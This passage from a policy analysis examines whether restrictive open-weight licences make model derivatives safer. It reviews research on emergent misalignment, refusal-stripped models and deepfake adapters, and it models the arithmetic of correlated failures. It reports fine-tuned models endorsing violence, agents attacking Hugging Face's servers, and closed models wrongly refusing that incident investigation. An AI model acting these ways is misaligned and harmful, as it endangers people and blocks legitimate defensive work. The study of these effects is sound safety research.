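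These seven models lost an average of 3.1 points compared with Meta's instruction-tuned version on a safety score combining five sets of tests. The median loss was 2.0 points and the standard deviation 6.1. One model, Vikhr-Instruct, gained 6.2 points, while the worst lost 14.2. Han and Takahashi report a mean loss of 4.9 because they include Meta's original Llama, before its instruction training. The seven lost about 9 points on general knowledge and reasoning, so modification damaged their abilities more than their safety. A smaller group of Qwen3-1.7B models did not lose safety on average.

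One of the seven was a version whose maker had deliberately removed refusals. It lost only 1.9 points, less than a coding assistant did. Either the removal worked badly or the average over several tests hides its effect.

Seven models are too few to show how common dangerous derivatives are. Even if Han and Takahashi had picked the seven at random and found none dangerous, the true share could still have been as high as 35%, since at that share a random sample of seven would include no dangerous models about 5% of the time (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05).

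Medical models tend to be less safe than their base models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, compared two medical models with the Qwen3 models they came from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 at 8 billion parameters and from 6.40 to 4.85 at 32 billion. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than their base models, but UltraMedical was consistently safer than its own. Medical training evidently doesn't have to reduce safety, but it probably does when developers measure only clinical accuracy.

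### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow task sometimes changes its behaviour on subjects that were not in the training data. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then gave answers endorsing violence against people when asked about unrelated matters. They called this emergent misalignment.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) looked for the effect in 12 open-weight models. It compared two versions of each model, one trained on insecure code and one on secure code, to separate the effect from the safety loss that any fine-tuning can cause. Both versions completed 240 unfinished sentences three times each. One of these was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote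 about threatening the person with a gun.

Of the 12 models, only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion showed the effect with both random seeds. Three more showed it with one seed. The effect was stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity.

Other training data can give much higher rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 26.8% of cases after narrow medical training, 27.3% after sports and 34.5% after finance. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no effect after training on insecure code but a rate of about 42% after training on medical data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an open-weights study by Dickson that found rates well under 1%. A single figure for how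 often fine-tuning causes emergent misalignment would therefore be of little use.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight open-weight models trained on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways. The standard tests can also count a loss of ability as misalignment, much as Llama Guard did with single-letter answers.

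Developers can often avoid this misalignment by stopping training sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model every few steps and looked for the last version that was no more misaligned than the model trained on secure code. That version had learned at least 90% of the task in five of the seven affected runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two. This approach requires testing for misalignment during training, which takes time and money.

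The correlation with size matters for the 2026 licences because the new revenue thresholds mostly apply to very large models. Kimi K3 has about four times as many parameters as the largest model in Schreiber and Goldstein's study. Fine-tuning it may carry a greater risk of emergent misalignment than fine-tuning a small Qwen model, though nobody has shown that the trend continues to models of that size.

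### Models altered on purpose

Some people modify models to remove their refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for models modified this way and published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies. Three accounts had published 52% of the copies. About 89 new originals appeared each month until late 2025, and about 338 a month after that, once someone had released software that automated the work.

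An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), identified 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or about 1.7%. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, which implies about 180 million in total. A few popular models probably account for most of those downloads, and automated requests inflate the number. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of these models as not suitable for all audiences.

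10a Labs' percentages allow a rough comparison between licences. Llama 3.2's terms prohibit removing safety measures, while Qwen's Apache licence does not. Llama and Qwen each account for about 30% of the models 10a Labs found, but Hugging Face has counted 4.7 times as many derivatives of Qwen as of Llama. A Llama derivative was therefore, if anything, more likely to have had its refusals removed. This doesn't show that the clause had no effect, because Llama was the more popular base in 2024, when many of these models appeared. But if the clause did deter people, the effect was too small to stand out in this comparison.

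The number of models with weakened refusals is also a poor measure of harm. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended these models. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, and the rest had functions that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Refusals can also hinder defensive work. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when Hugging Face investigated the attack on its servers by OpenAI's agents, closed models refused to help because their safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack, so its staff used open-weight models instead.

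An adapter can make an image model dangerous without removing any refusals, by teaching it to depict a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that users of Civitai had tagged 34,439 models "Celebrity" by December 2024, and that these had been downloaded 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Adapters made up 80% of the models. One account had uploaded 975 of them, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared just one.

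Hawkins and colleagues then collected variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and Hugging Face, left out the little-used ones and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand. They judged that 7.3% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants were meant to depict identifiable people. Of these models, 96% targeted women, and none of the descriptions mentioned consent. For ethical reasons the researchers generated no images, so the figures reflect what uploaders advertised, not what people made with the models.

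Flux variants were about four times as likely to depict real people, even though the licence of the most popular Flux model bans commercial use. This is probably because Flux was newer and produced better images.

| Source | What it counted | Data to | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Original language models with refusals removed | March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Compressed copies of them | March 2026 | 8,164 |
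| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Language models with refusals removed | March 2025 | 11,598 |
| CBS News | Search results for one common label | 2026 | Over 8,000 |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Civitai models tagged "Celebrity" | December 2024 | 34,439 |

Adding these numbers together would count many language models several times. The image models are a separate problem. The 34,439 includes adapters that nobody has used for sexual images and many that people almost certainly have.

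### Derivatives that are safer than their base models

Researchers have also used modification to make models safer. Llama Guard 3, the judge in the 2026 Canadian study, is a derivative of Llama 3.1 that Meta fine-tuned to recognise unsafe content. The 2025 study's judge was a Mistral model that outside researchers had fine-tuned on 2,640 labelled answers. Its chance-corrected agreement with human annotators was 81%. Meta was modifying its own model, but the researchers who built the Mistral-based judge needed Mistral's permission to modify its model and share the result.

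Developers who fine-tune a model for another purpose can also protect or restore its safety. The simplest method is to mix examples of good refusals into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 500 such examples to the Alpaca dataset, fine-tuning raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 19.7%, instead of to 31.8%. Adding 1,000 examples did no better than adding 500.

SafeLoRA repairs an adapter after training. It works roughly like this:

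1. Subtract the weights of the model before safety training from the weights after it. The difference shows which directions in the weights are associated with safe behaviour.
2. Compare each layer's adapter update with those directions.
3. If an update differs too much, replace it with its projection onto them.

SafeLoRA needs no new data or training, but it needs the base model's weights from both before and after safety training, so the developer has to publish the earlier version too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the most accurate SafeLoRA models with the most accurate ordinary fine-tunes. SafeLoRA gave a lower harmfulness rate in 11 of 16 cases and a higher one in the other five. It often reduced accuracy, especially for the Llama models.

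Han and Takahashi's patch works on models that somebody else has already fine-tuned. They extract a direction associated with safety from the original instruction-tuned model and package it as a small adapter. Anyone with a derivative of that model can load or remove the patch without any training. On the Llama models, it raised the safety score by about 8.5 points, which more than made up for the average loss, with little increase in wrongful refusals. On the Qwen models, gains in safety came with larger drawbacks elsewhere.

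| Method | Model and training | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 safety examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | Harmfulness rate | 31.8% | 19.7% |
| SafeLoRA | Llama 8B, mathematics | Harmfulness rate | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| SafeLoRA | Qwen 8B, science | Harmfulness rate | 5.7% | 9.7% |
| Safety patch | Eight Llama 1B models | Mean safety score relative to the instruction-tuned model | −4.9 | +3.6 |

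These methods help developers who want a safe model. Han and Takahashi don't claim that their patch resists deliberate attempts to defeat it, and the owner of a fine-tune can leave it out. A licence that bans sharing modified versions could also stop people from distributing the repaired models.

Some safety research needs models that are less safe than the original. Schreiber and Goldstein had to produce misaligned models to discover that stopping training early prevents emergent misalignment. Han and Takahashi needed other people's published fine-tunes, including unsafe ones, to test whether one patch would work on all of them. A licence clause like NVIDIA's former one on guardrails could deter such work.

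### Safeguards that don't depend on the licence

A model trained to refuse requests for dangerous knowledge still contains that knowledge, so someone only has to remove the refusals to misuse it. Developers can instead filter out texts on a dangerous subject before training, so that anyone who wants to misuse the model has to supply the missing knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that this filtering prevents misuse of open-weight models more robustly, but it describes the technical protections for such models as immature overall.

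Filtering pretraining data should work best when the dangerous knowledge appears in a fairly distinct set of texts, as some of the biology relevant to weapons does. It would do little against adapters that generate images of celebrities, because a model that can draw faces can learn to draw a new one. It also doesn't seem to prevent emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which none of four choices of pretraining data prevented it, including the one that produced the best-behaved model before fine-tuning.

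Developers can also try to train a model so that its refusals survive later changes. Han and Takahashi's survey found that researchers work on this less often than on repairing models afterwards. More safety training of the usual kind may not be enough. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, the models that behaved best at the start deteriorated most after training on insecure code, even after accounting for model size. Schreiber and Goldstein caution that these models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

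Free Press Journal, summarising a post on the PyTorch blog, reports that Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training to make it harder to misuse when people run it without outside guardrails. The report includes no test results. It also describes misuse of the model as released, which is a different problem from keeping refusals intact through fine-tuning. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version with its refusals removed. That may be an exaggeration, but Meta would need to publish tests on modified copies to show that its model is an exception.

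Size gives very large models some protection for now. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which suits ordinary graphics cards and laptops. A company that rents out computing capacity to fine-tune a larger model like Kimi K3 can also check what its customers make. OpenAI may already do something similar with its closed models. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the model became safer, which they attribute to the service's safeguards. A company that hosts open-weight models could add such checks whether or not a licence required them.

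Qi and colleagues suggested that a licence could require a fine-tune to pass the original developer's safety tests before its maker publishes it. This would address accidental damage directly, and honest developers would probably comply if the tests were cheap. The licence would have to specify the tests carefully, because Llama 8B's mathematics version would have passed one benchmark and failed another. The tests would also need a baseline, which model documentation often doesn't provide. Chae and colleagues found that 75.2% of the 500 most downloaded models had some safety information, but this was often general warnings without test conditions or observed failures. Even a well-designed test would miss some deliberate misuse, since Qi and colleagues showed that a model can pass a standard safety test and still behave harmfully in other conditions.

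## Whether fewer derivatives make the whole population safer

A licence can halve the number of derivatives without halving the danger, because it deters some makers much more than others. Its effect also depends on whether one measures the population's safety by the chance that at least one model is dangerous, by how much safety varies among the models, or by their tendency to fail together. No published study appears to have measured a licence's effect on any of these, so the calculations below use assumed numbers. These help to identify which assumptions matter, but they can't show how large the effect would be for a real model.

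### The chance of at least one dangerous derivative

Call a derivative dangerous if it gives people substantial help with serious harm. Suppose that each of n derivatives has a probability p of being dangerous and that these risks are independent. A single derivative is not dangerous with probability 1 − p, and all n are not dangerous with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one dangerous derivative is therefore

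P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each derivative has an independent 0.1% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 63% with 1,000 derivatives and 39% with 500. Halving a larger population lowers that chance much less, from over 99.99% with 10,000 derivatives to 99.3% with 5,000. Hugging Face has counted about 150,000 derivatives of Qwen. At the same risk per derivative, a licence that removed half of them would still leave at least one dangerous derivative almost certain. If the risk per derivative were one in a million, the same licence would cut the chance of at least one from 14% to 7%.

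The formula uses the same p for every maker, but people who make dangerous models on purpose are the least likely to obey a licence. Suppose 1,000 people want to modify a model. Of these, 990 have lawful aims, and each has a 0.1% chance of producing a dangerous model by accident. The other ten want to produce one, and each has a 20% chance of succeeding. Suppose also that a restrictive licence deters half of the lawful makers and one of the other ten.

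| | Without the restriction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful makers | 990 | 495 |
| Deliberate makers | 10 | 9 |
| Expected dangerous derivatives, lawful makers | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Expected dangerous derivatives, deliberate makers | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| Expected dangerous derivatives, total | 2.99 | 2.30 |
| Chance of at least one | 96% | 92% |

The number of derivatives falls by half, the expected number of dangerous ones falls by 23%, and the chance of at least one dangerous derivative falls by only four percentage points. The average derivative's chance of being dangerous rises from 0.30% to 0.46%, because most of the people who left were harmless.

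Let a be the share of the expected danger that comes from lawful makers, and let q_L and q_D be the shares of lawful and deliberate makers whom the licence deters. The expected number of dangerous derivatives then falls by

a·q_L + (1 − a)·q_D

Here a is 0.33, which gives 0.33 × 0.5 + 0.67 × 0.1 = 0.23. The table below changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Expected dangerous derivatives | Chance of at least one |
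|---|---|---|
| None | 2.99 → 2.30 (−23%) | 96% → 92% |
| All 1,000 makers are lawful | 1.00 → 0.50 (−50%) | 63% → 39% |
| The licence deters five deliberate makers | 2.99 → 1.50 (−50%) | 96% → 80% |
| The licence deters no deliberate makers | 2.99 → 2.50 (−17%) | 96% → 93% |
| Lawful makers have a 1% risk each | 11.90 → 6.75 (−43%) | Over 99.9% → 99.9% |
| Every risk is 100 times smaller | 0.030 → 0.023 (−23%) | 2.9% → 2.3% |
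| Most of those deterred use another base model | 2.99 → 2.87 (−4%) | 96% → 95% |

The licence matters most when the danger is accidental, because the people causing it are then the ones who read licences. It also matters more if it deters deliberate makers, but so many models have been published with their refusals removed that there is little reason to expect this. Nearly all the benefit disappears when deterred makers switch to a model with easier terms. In the last row, three quarters of the deterred lawful makers and the one deterred deliberate maker switch and build the same thing. The restricted family then looks considerably safer, but the safety of the whole population barely changes.

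The two columns can also support different conclusions. If each lawful maker has a 1% risk of producing a dangerous derivative, the licence prevents about five such derivatives but barely changes the chance that at least one exists. Whether preventing those five matters depends on the kind of harm. A careless developer's medical assistant that gives bad advice harms its own users, and a second one harms other people, so preventing either does some good even if the other is still published.

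Many people can misuse a single modified model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for people who couldn't have done it themselves. If a licence prevents one of ten such models, most of its would-be users will download another. For this kind of harm, the chance of at least one dangerous derivative is the better measure, and it is also the measure a licence changes least.

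### The spread of safety across derivatives

The same licence can make the remaining derivatives more uneven. Suppose the lawful makers' models give harmful answers to one percentage point more requests than the base model does, on average, and the deliberate makers' models to 50 points more. Within each group, the standard deviation is six points. If w is the deliberate makers' share of all derivatives and g the gap between the two averages, the variance of the whole population is

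6² + w(1 − w)g²

With the restriction, w rises from 1% to 1.8%, and the standard deviation rises from 7.7 points to 8.8. The average increase in harmful answers also goes up, from 1.5 points to 1.9, although there are fewer harmful models.

A clause that requires people to test their models could have the opposite effect. If testing cut the standard deviation among lawful makers from six points to three and drove nobody away, the spread across all derivatives would fall to 5.7 points, but the ten deliberate makers would carry on as before. A narrower spread isn't always an improvement, since a licence that deterred people from making unusually safe models would also narrow the spread.

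### Why correlation matters more than the number of forks

Derivatives of one base model may share a weakness, such as a way of phrasing requests that gets past their refusals. Before anyone discovers the trick, nobody knows how badly each model will fail. Let σ² be the variance of each model's failure rate, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The sum over n models has a variance of nσ² from the models themselves plus n(n − 1)ρσ² from all the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average failure rate:

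σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

A large variance means a real possibility that most of the models will fail at once. The table lists the variance as a multiple of σ².

| Correlation (ρ) | 10 models | 500 models | 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.102 | 0.101 |
| 0.3 | 0.370 | 0.301 | 0.301 |
| 0.6 | 0.640 | 0.601 | 0.600 |

Halving the number of models from 1,000 to 500 would double the variance if the models were independent, but raises it by only about 0.2% if their correlation is 0.3. As n grows, the variance approaches ρσ², so a thousand forks with that correlation offer about as much protection against a common failure as 3.3 independent models would. A licence that halves the number of forks barely changes this risk unless it also changes how similar the forks are.

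A restriction can change that similarity by moving developers between model families. The chance that two randomly chosen derivatives belong to the same family is 1/N, where N is the effective number of families. If ρ_w is the correlation within a family and ρ_b the correlation between families, the average across a large population is

ρ_b + (ρ_w − ρ_b) / N

Suppose ρ_w is 0.6 and ρ_b is 0.2. N was 2.0 for new derivatives in February 2026, which gives an average correlation of 0.40. In the earlier example of a restriction on Qwen, N rose to 3.1, which would lower the average correlation to 0.33. In the example of Meta adopting the restriction and losing developers to Qwen, N fell to 1.7, which would raise the average to 0.44. The total number of derivatives fell slightly in both examples, but the risk of a common failure fell in the first and rose in the second.

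Correlated risks also make a population of similar models less likely to contain any dangerous derivatives. If 1,000 derivatives each have a 0.1% risk of being dangerous, the expected number of dangerous ones is one. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 63%. If the danger depends entirely on a flaw that the base model has with a probability of 0.1%, the chance is only 0.1%, but all 1,000 derivatives would be dangerous if the flaw were present.

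### Evidence on shared errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest measurement of how often different models make the same mistakes. It compares the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had picked at random. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

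When two models both got a Hugging Face question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 7.6 percentage points more often if they shared an architecture, and 6.6 points more often if they came from the same company. Two models of average accuracy that shared neither still gave the same wrong answer in about 40% of such cases. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even across companies. A developer who moves from one leading family to another may therefore find that the new model repeats more of the old one's errors than expected.

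Counting model families by their published labels could miss close similarities between models. Two models that Kim and colleagues compared, one from Google and one from the software company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

These percentages measure agreement on wrong answers, not correlation between failure rates, so they can't be used as ρ in the formula above. The questions also tested knowledge rather than safety. The results make complete independence between model families implausible, but a licensor can't use them to work out how many of its forks would fail under one attack.

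Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested more directly whether shared components cause shared failures in *Picking on the Same Person*. They divided the rate at which all the models failed the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. For example, two models that each fail 10% of people would both fail the same person 1% of the time if their failures were independent. If they actually do so 4% of the time, the ratio is 4.

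Models trained on the same data generally had higher ratios than models trained on separate samples from the same source. Sharing a base model gave mixed results. For tasks on photographs of faces, Bommasani and colleagues found that models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models adapted from a shared base model, the reverse of what they expected. Training only a small classifier on top of the base model produced more shared failures than fine-tuning did, for both images and text.

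In one of their text experiments, which is relevant to adapters, a light fine-tuning method that left 99.92% of the base model's parameters unchanged produced about as many shared failures as full fine-tuning, which can change all of them. The share of weights a derivative inherits is therefore a poor guide to the share of weaknesses it inherits. The experiments used fairly small classifiers that predate current chatbots, so they do not show how often a jailbreak that works on a large language model would also work on its derivatives.

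Direct evidence on inherited safety flaws is scarce. Tse and colleagues warn that biases and vulnerabilities in a few popular base models can spread to many applications and cause correlated failures, but they present no measurements of their own. An attack on a base model seems likely to work on a lightly modified copy, and less likely to work on an extensively retrained one. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, suggest that easy customisation may make applications behave more diversely, which would lower ρ in the formula. A licence that permits fine-tuning could then reduce shared failures, but only if people change their models in different ways.

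### When shared errors do harm

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study a related problem in hiring, where two firms each want to hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and the second hires the highest-ranked candidate left on its list.

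If two firms use the same algorithm to rank candidates, the firm that picks second must take the next name on a list containing the same mistakes, whereas making its own ranking would give it a fresh look at the candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that sharing an algorithm can hurt both firms even without a sudden failure. Under fairly general conditions, the algorithm can be accurate enough for each firm to prefer it whatever the other does, yet leave both worse off than if they had ranked candidates independently.

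This result shows only that a loss is possible, and the loss may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a hiring market where firms receive advice, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market. The results of both papers also depend on firms competing for candidates. Two hospitals using the same unsafe medical model don't compete for its answers, so neither paper measures that danger. The analogy does apply to the choice of a base model, because every developer may sensibly pick the safest one available and all of them may then be exposed to the same flaw.

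Kim and colleagues simulated a hiring market with real CVs and 20 language models. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms using different models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' choices had been independent, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%.

Differences between models, which protect users who need at least one to work properly, also help an attacker who needs only one to fail. Suppose someone sends a harmful request to 20 models, each of which answers a quarter of such requests. By the same arithmetic, if their refusals are independent, the chance that at least one model answers is 99.7%. If their refusals overlap as much as the hiring decisions did, the chance is about 80%.

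### Finding and fixing flaws

Tse and colleagues note that a fix helps an open-weight model's derivatives only if their maintainers adopt it. Derivatives can also remain in circulation after the developer withdraws the base model. If 30% of 1,000 derivatives adopted a fix, 700 would keep the flaw. In the example with the restrictive licence, there are only 504 derivatives, so about 350 would keep the flaw at the same adoption rate.

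A smaller population of models is therefore easier to correct, provided that users of the missing forks have moved to better-maintained models. The restriction reduces the number of people exposed if these users switch to the original developer's model through a host that updates it promptly, but not if they move to another neglected fork.

A licence restriction can also make a model less safe by reducing the chance that someone finds a flaw so that it can be fixed. Suppose 100 outside teams modify a model in ways that might reveal a serious weakness, and each has an independent 2% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If a licence deters half of them, the chance falls to 64%. This 23-point drop is larger than the four-point reduction in the chance of a dangerous derivative in the earlier example, because research teams, unlike deliberate wrongdoers,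 generally follow licences.

That comparison exaggerates the value of forks if most of their makers never look for flaws. Anyone allowed to download and run a model can test its answers without making a derivative, but testing how easily someone could remove its safeguards requires making one. Tse and colleagues recommend this second test before any open release, because tests of the unmodified model can miss what a determined person could make it do. A licence that bans the removal of safeguards should therefore exempt people who remove them for testing.

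Finding a flaw also protects only the derivatives that adopt the fix. If the chance of finding the flaw is 87% and 30% of derivatives adopt the fix, the expected share protected is 26%. With half as many teams, it is 19%. If better notices to maintainers raised adoption to 60%, the share would be 38% even with half as many teams. A reliable record of which models derive from which would help more here than a larger number of forks.

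Scrutiny before release avoids the adoption problem, because the developer still has the only copy and can change it. Z.AI, which wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, gave security partners early access to its GLM-5.3 model and published the weights after the evaluations. But Z.AI chose the partners, so this early testing doesn't replace the unexpected tests that outsiders run after release.

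### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026, some US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026) reported 77 signatory companies, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported 235 by 2 August.

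The letter is about government bans, and signing it doesn't commit a company to permissive licences. Meta and Black Forest Labs both signed it and attach conditions to derivatives of their own models. The letter's safety arguments still apply to licences, because a private restriction, like a ban, can reduce the number of people who examine and improve a model.

The signatories concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They argue that many teams working in the open will find and repair more flaws, that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that a few closed models create single points of failure. The discovery calculation supports the argument about many teams, though a repair still has to reach the forks.

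Concentration matters, as the argument about single points of failure holds, but open models are concentrated too. Thousands of forks of one base model can share its flaws, so the number of forks is poor evidence of resilience. How long a failure lasts also matters. In an invented example, a flaw affects a closed model with 50% of all users, and its developer fixes it in two days. Another flaw affects an open family with 20% of all users, and 70% of those users remain exposed for 100 days. Multiplying the share of all users exposed by the number of days gives 1 for the closed model and 14 for the open family. The closed model would lose this advantage if its developer failed to notice the flaw.

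A recent example supports the signatories on defence. Hugging Face used an open-weight model, which The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* identifies as GLM 5.2, to investigate the attack on its servers. This is good evidence for keeping capable open-weight models available, but weaker evidence for derivatives, because the investigators needed a model that would answer, whether or not anyone had modified it.

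Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models. He considers them potentially riskier than closed ones, but argues that banning American businesses from using them wouldn't reduce misuse, because the bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

This is the selection problem from the example of the 1,000 makers, applied to a government ban. The same objection applies equally to a licence whose terms mainly deter companies, but it is weaker against a clause meant to prevent accidents, because legitimate businesses can cause accidents.

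Amodei disputes the letter's claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a vaccine would take years to develop and distribute. A better chance of discovering a weakness wouldn't be enough in such a case, because the defence would arrive too late. The letter's argument is more persuasive for software flaws that a company can patch within hours.

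He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. Testing could make a model safer only if the developer responded to the results, for example by removing a dangerous capability or keeping the weights private. Suppose this halved the risk from every maker in the example, lawful or deliberate. The expected number of dangerous derivatives would fall from 2.99 to 1.50 and the chance of at least one from 96% to 79%, and all 1,000 people could still make their models. The restrictive licence reduced these figures only to 2.30 and 92%, and it halved the number of derivatives.

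### Marginal risk

The calculations so far leave out what people could do without the derivatives. Kapoor and colleagues argue that researchers should measure marginal risk, the harm that open models add to what closed models and older technology already make possible. They ask researchers to identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, present evidence of the added risk, consider how easily society could defend against it, and state the remaining uncertainties. Six of the seven misuse studies they examined in 2024 did not complete all of these steps.

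A licence on one model can do very little to limit a capability that many other models already have. If q is the chance that equally useful help is available elsewhere, a population of derivatives adds only (1 − q)P to the chance that somebody can get that help. When q is 90%, the restrictive licence's reduction of four percentage points shrinks to 0.4 percentage points.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two threats. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged the added risk from sexual images of real people made without consent to be considerable, because fine-tuned models let people without technical skills target a particular person.

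With intimate images, the number of derivatives matters. An adapter trained on one woman's face doesn't replace an adapter trained on another's, so preventing half of them could prevent roughly half the harm. But Kapoor and colleagues say that malicious users can easily ignore use restrictions, and they favour action against the distribution of models tailored to making such images. A platform that removes such an adapter also affects people who never intended to follow its licence.

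Kapoor and colleagues made their judgement about software vulnerabilities in February 2024, more than two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and it may no longer hold. The models behind those agents were closed, but open models may acquire similar abilities. Kapoor and colleagues expected marginal risk to change with capabilities and defences, so a different judgement now would be consistent with their method.

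The choice of baseline is a more basic difficulty. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% over the one before, the total rises by 63%, even though every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. Comparing each model with those available at a fixed earlier date, as well as with its latest competitors, would show the accumulated increase.

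### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning people can also produce a dangerous derivative by misjudging the consequences. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. If each member acts on their own judgement of the common good, someone will take it more often than is best for the group, because the person who acts tends to be the one who most overestimates the benefits.

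Suppose five researchers are each considering whether to publish a model that doesn't refuse requests, so that others can study it. Publication would do net harm, with a true value of −1 on some scale. Each researcher's estimate of that value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, so each has a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking publication worthwhile. If they decide separately, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%. If they publish only when a majority is in favour, the chance of publication is 3%.

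The unilateralist's curse provides the strongest theoretical case for restricting derivatives. The argument about misuse is weakened because wrongdoers ignore licences, but the curse arises among conscientious people, who mostly follow them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, the 2016 version, proposes the same remedy as the working paper, a principle that discourages people from acting alone.

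A licence applies that principle imperfectly. It gives the decision to the base model's developer, which might be no better at judging the consequences than one of the five researchers. The chance of error would then be 16%, which is lower than 58% but much higher than under a majority vote. The developer may also have commercial reasons to refuse. A clause that sent requests to an independent panel would fit the argument better, but it would be far too slow for the thousands of ordinary fine-tunes that pose no such risk.

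*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, objects that acting without general consent has often turned out well, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. The arithmetic also favours independent decisions when publication would do good. If its true value is +1, each researcher has an 84% chance of recognising this, so at least one of the five will almost certainly publish, whereas a developer with sole control would wrongly refuse 16% of the time. The case for requiring permission is therefore strongest for changes that are irreversible and probably harmful, such as restoring a dangerous capability that the developer removed, and weak for a better translation model.

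## How governments and standards bodies treat restrictive licences

Public authorities and open-source organisations judge a model licence mainly by the rights it gives users and by how much the developer discloses. The European Union also considers how much computing went into training. These tests don't measure the number or safety of derivatives, but they can affect both, because a developer may write its licence to pass a test or decide that passing isn't worth the lost revenue.

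### Duties that a free licence removes in the EU

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists five duties that the EU's AI Act places on a company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. The company must keep technical documentation for the authorities, provide information to businesses that build the model into their products, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A company based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

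A free and open-source licence exempts the developer from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a training summary, because a free licence reveals little about training data. To qualify for the exemption, the developer must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on using the model, and it can't charge for the model.

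The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the open-source exemption as requiring a licence that lets people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Withholding any one of these rights is enough to lose the exemption, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes in *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*.

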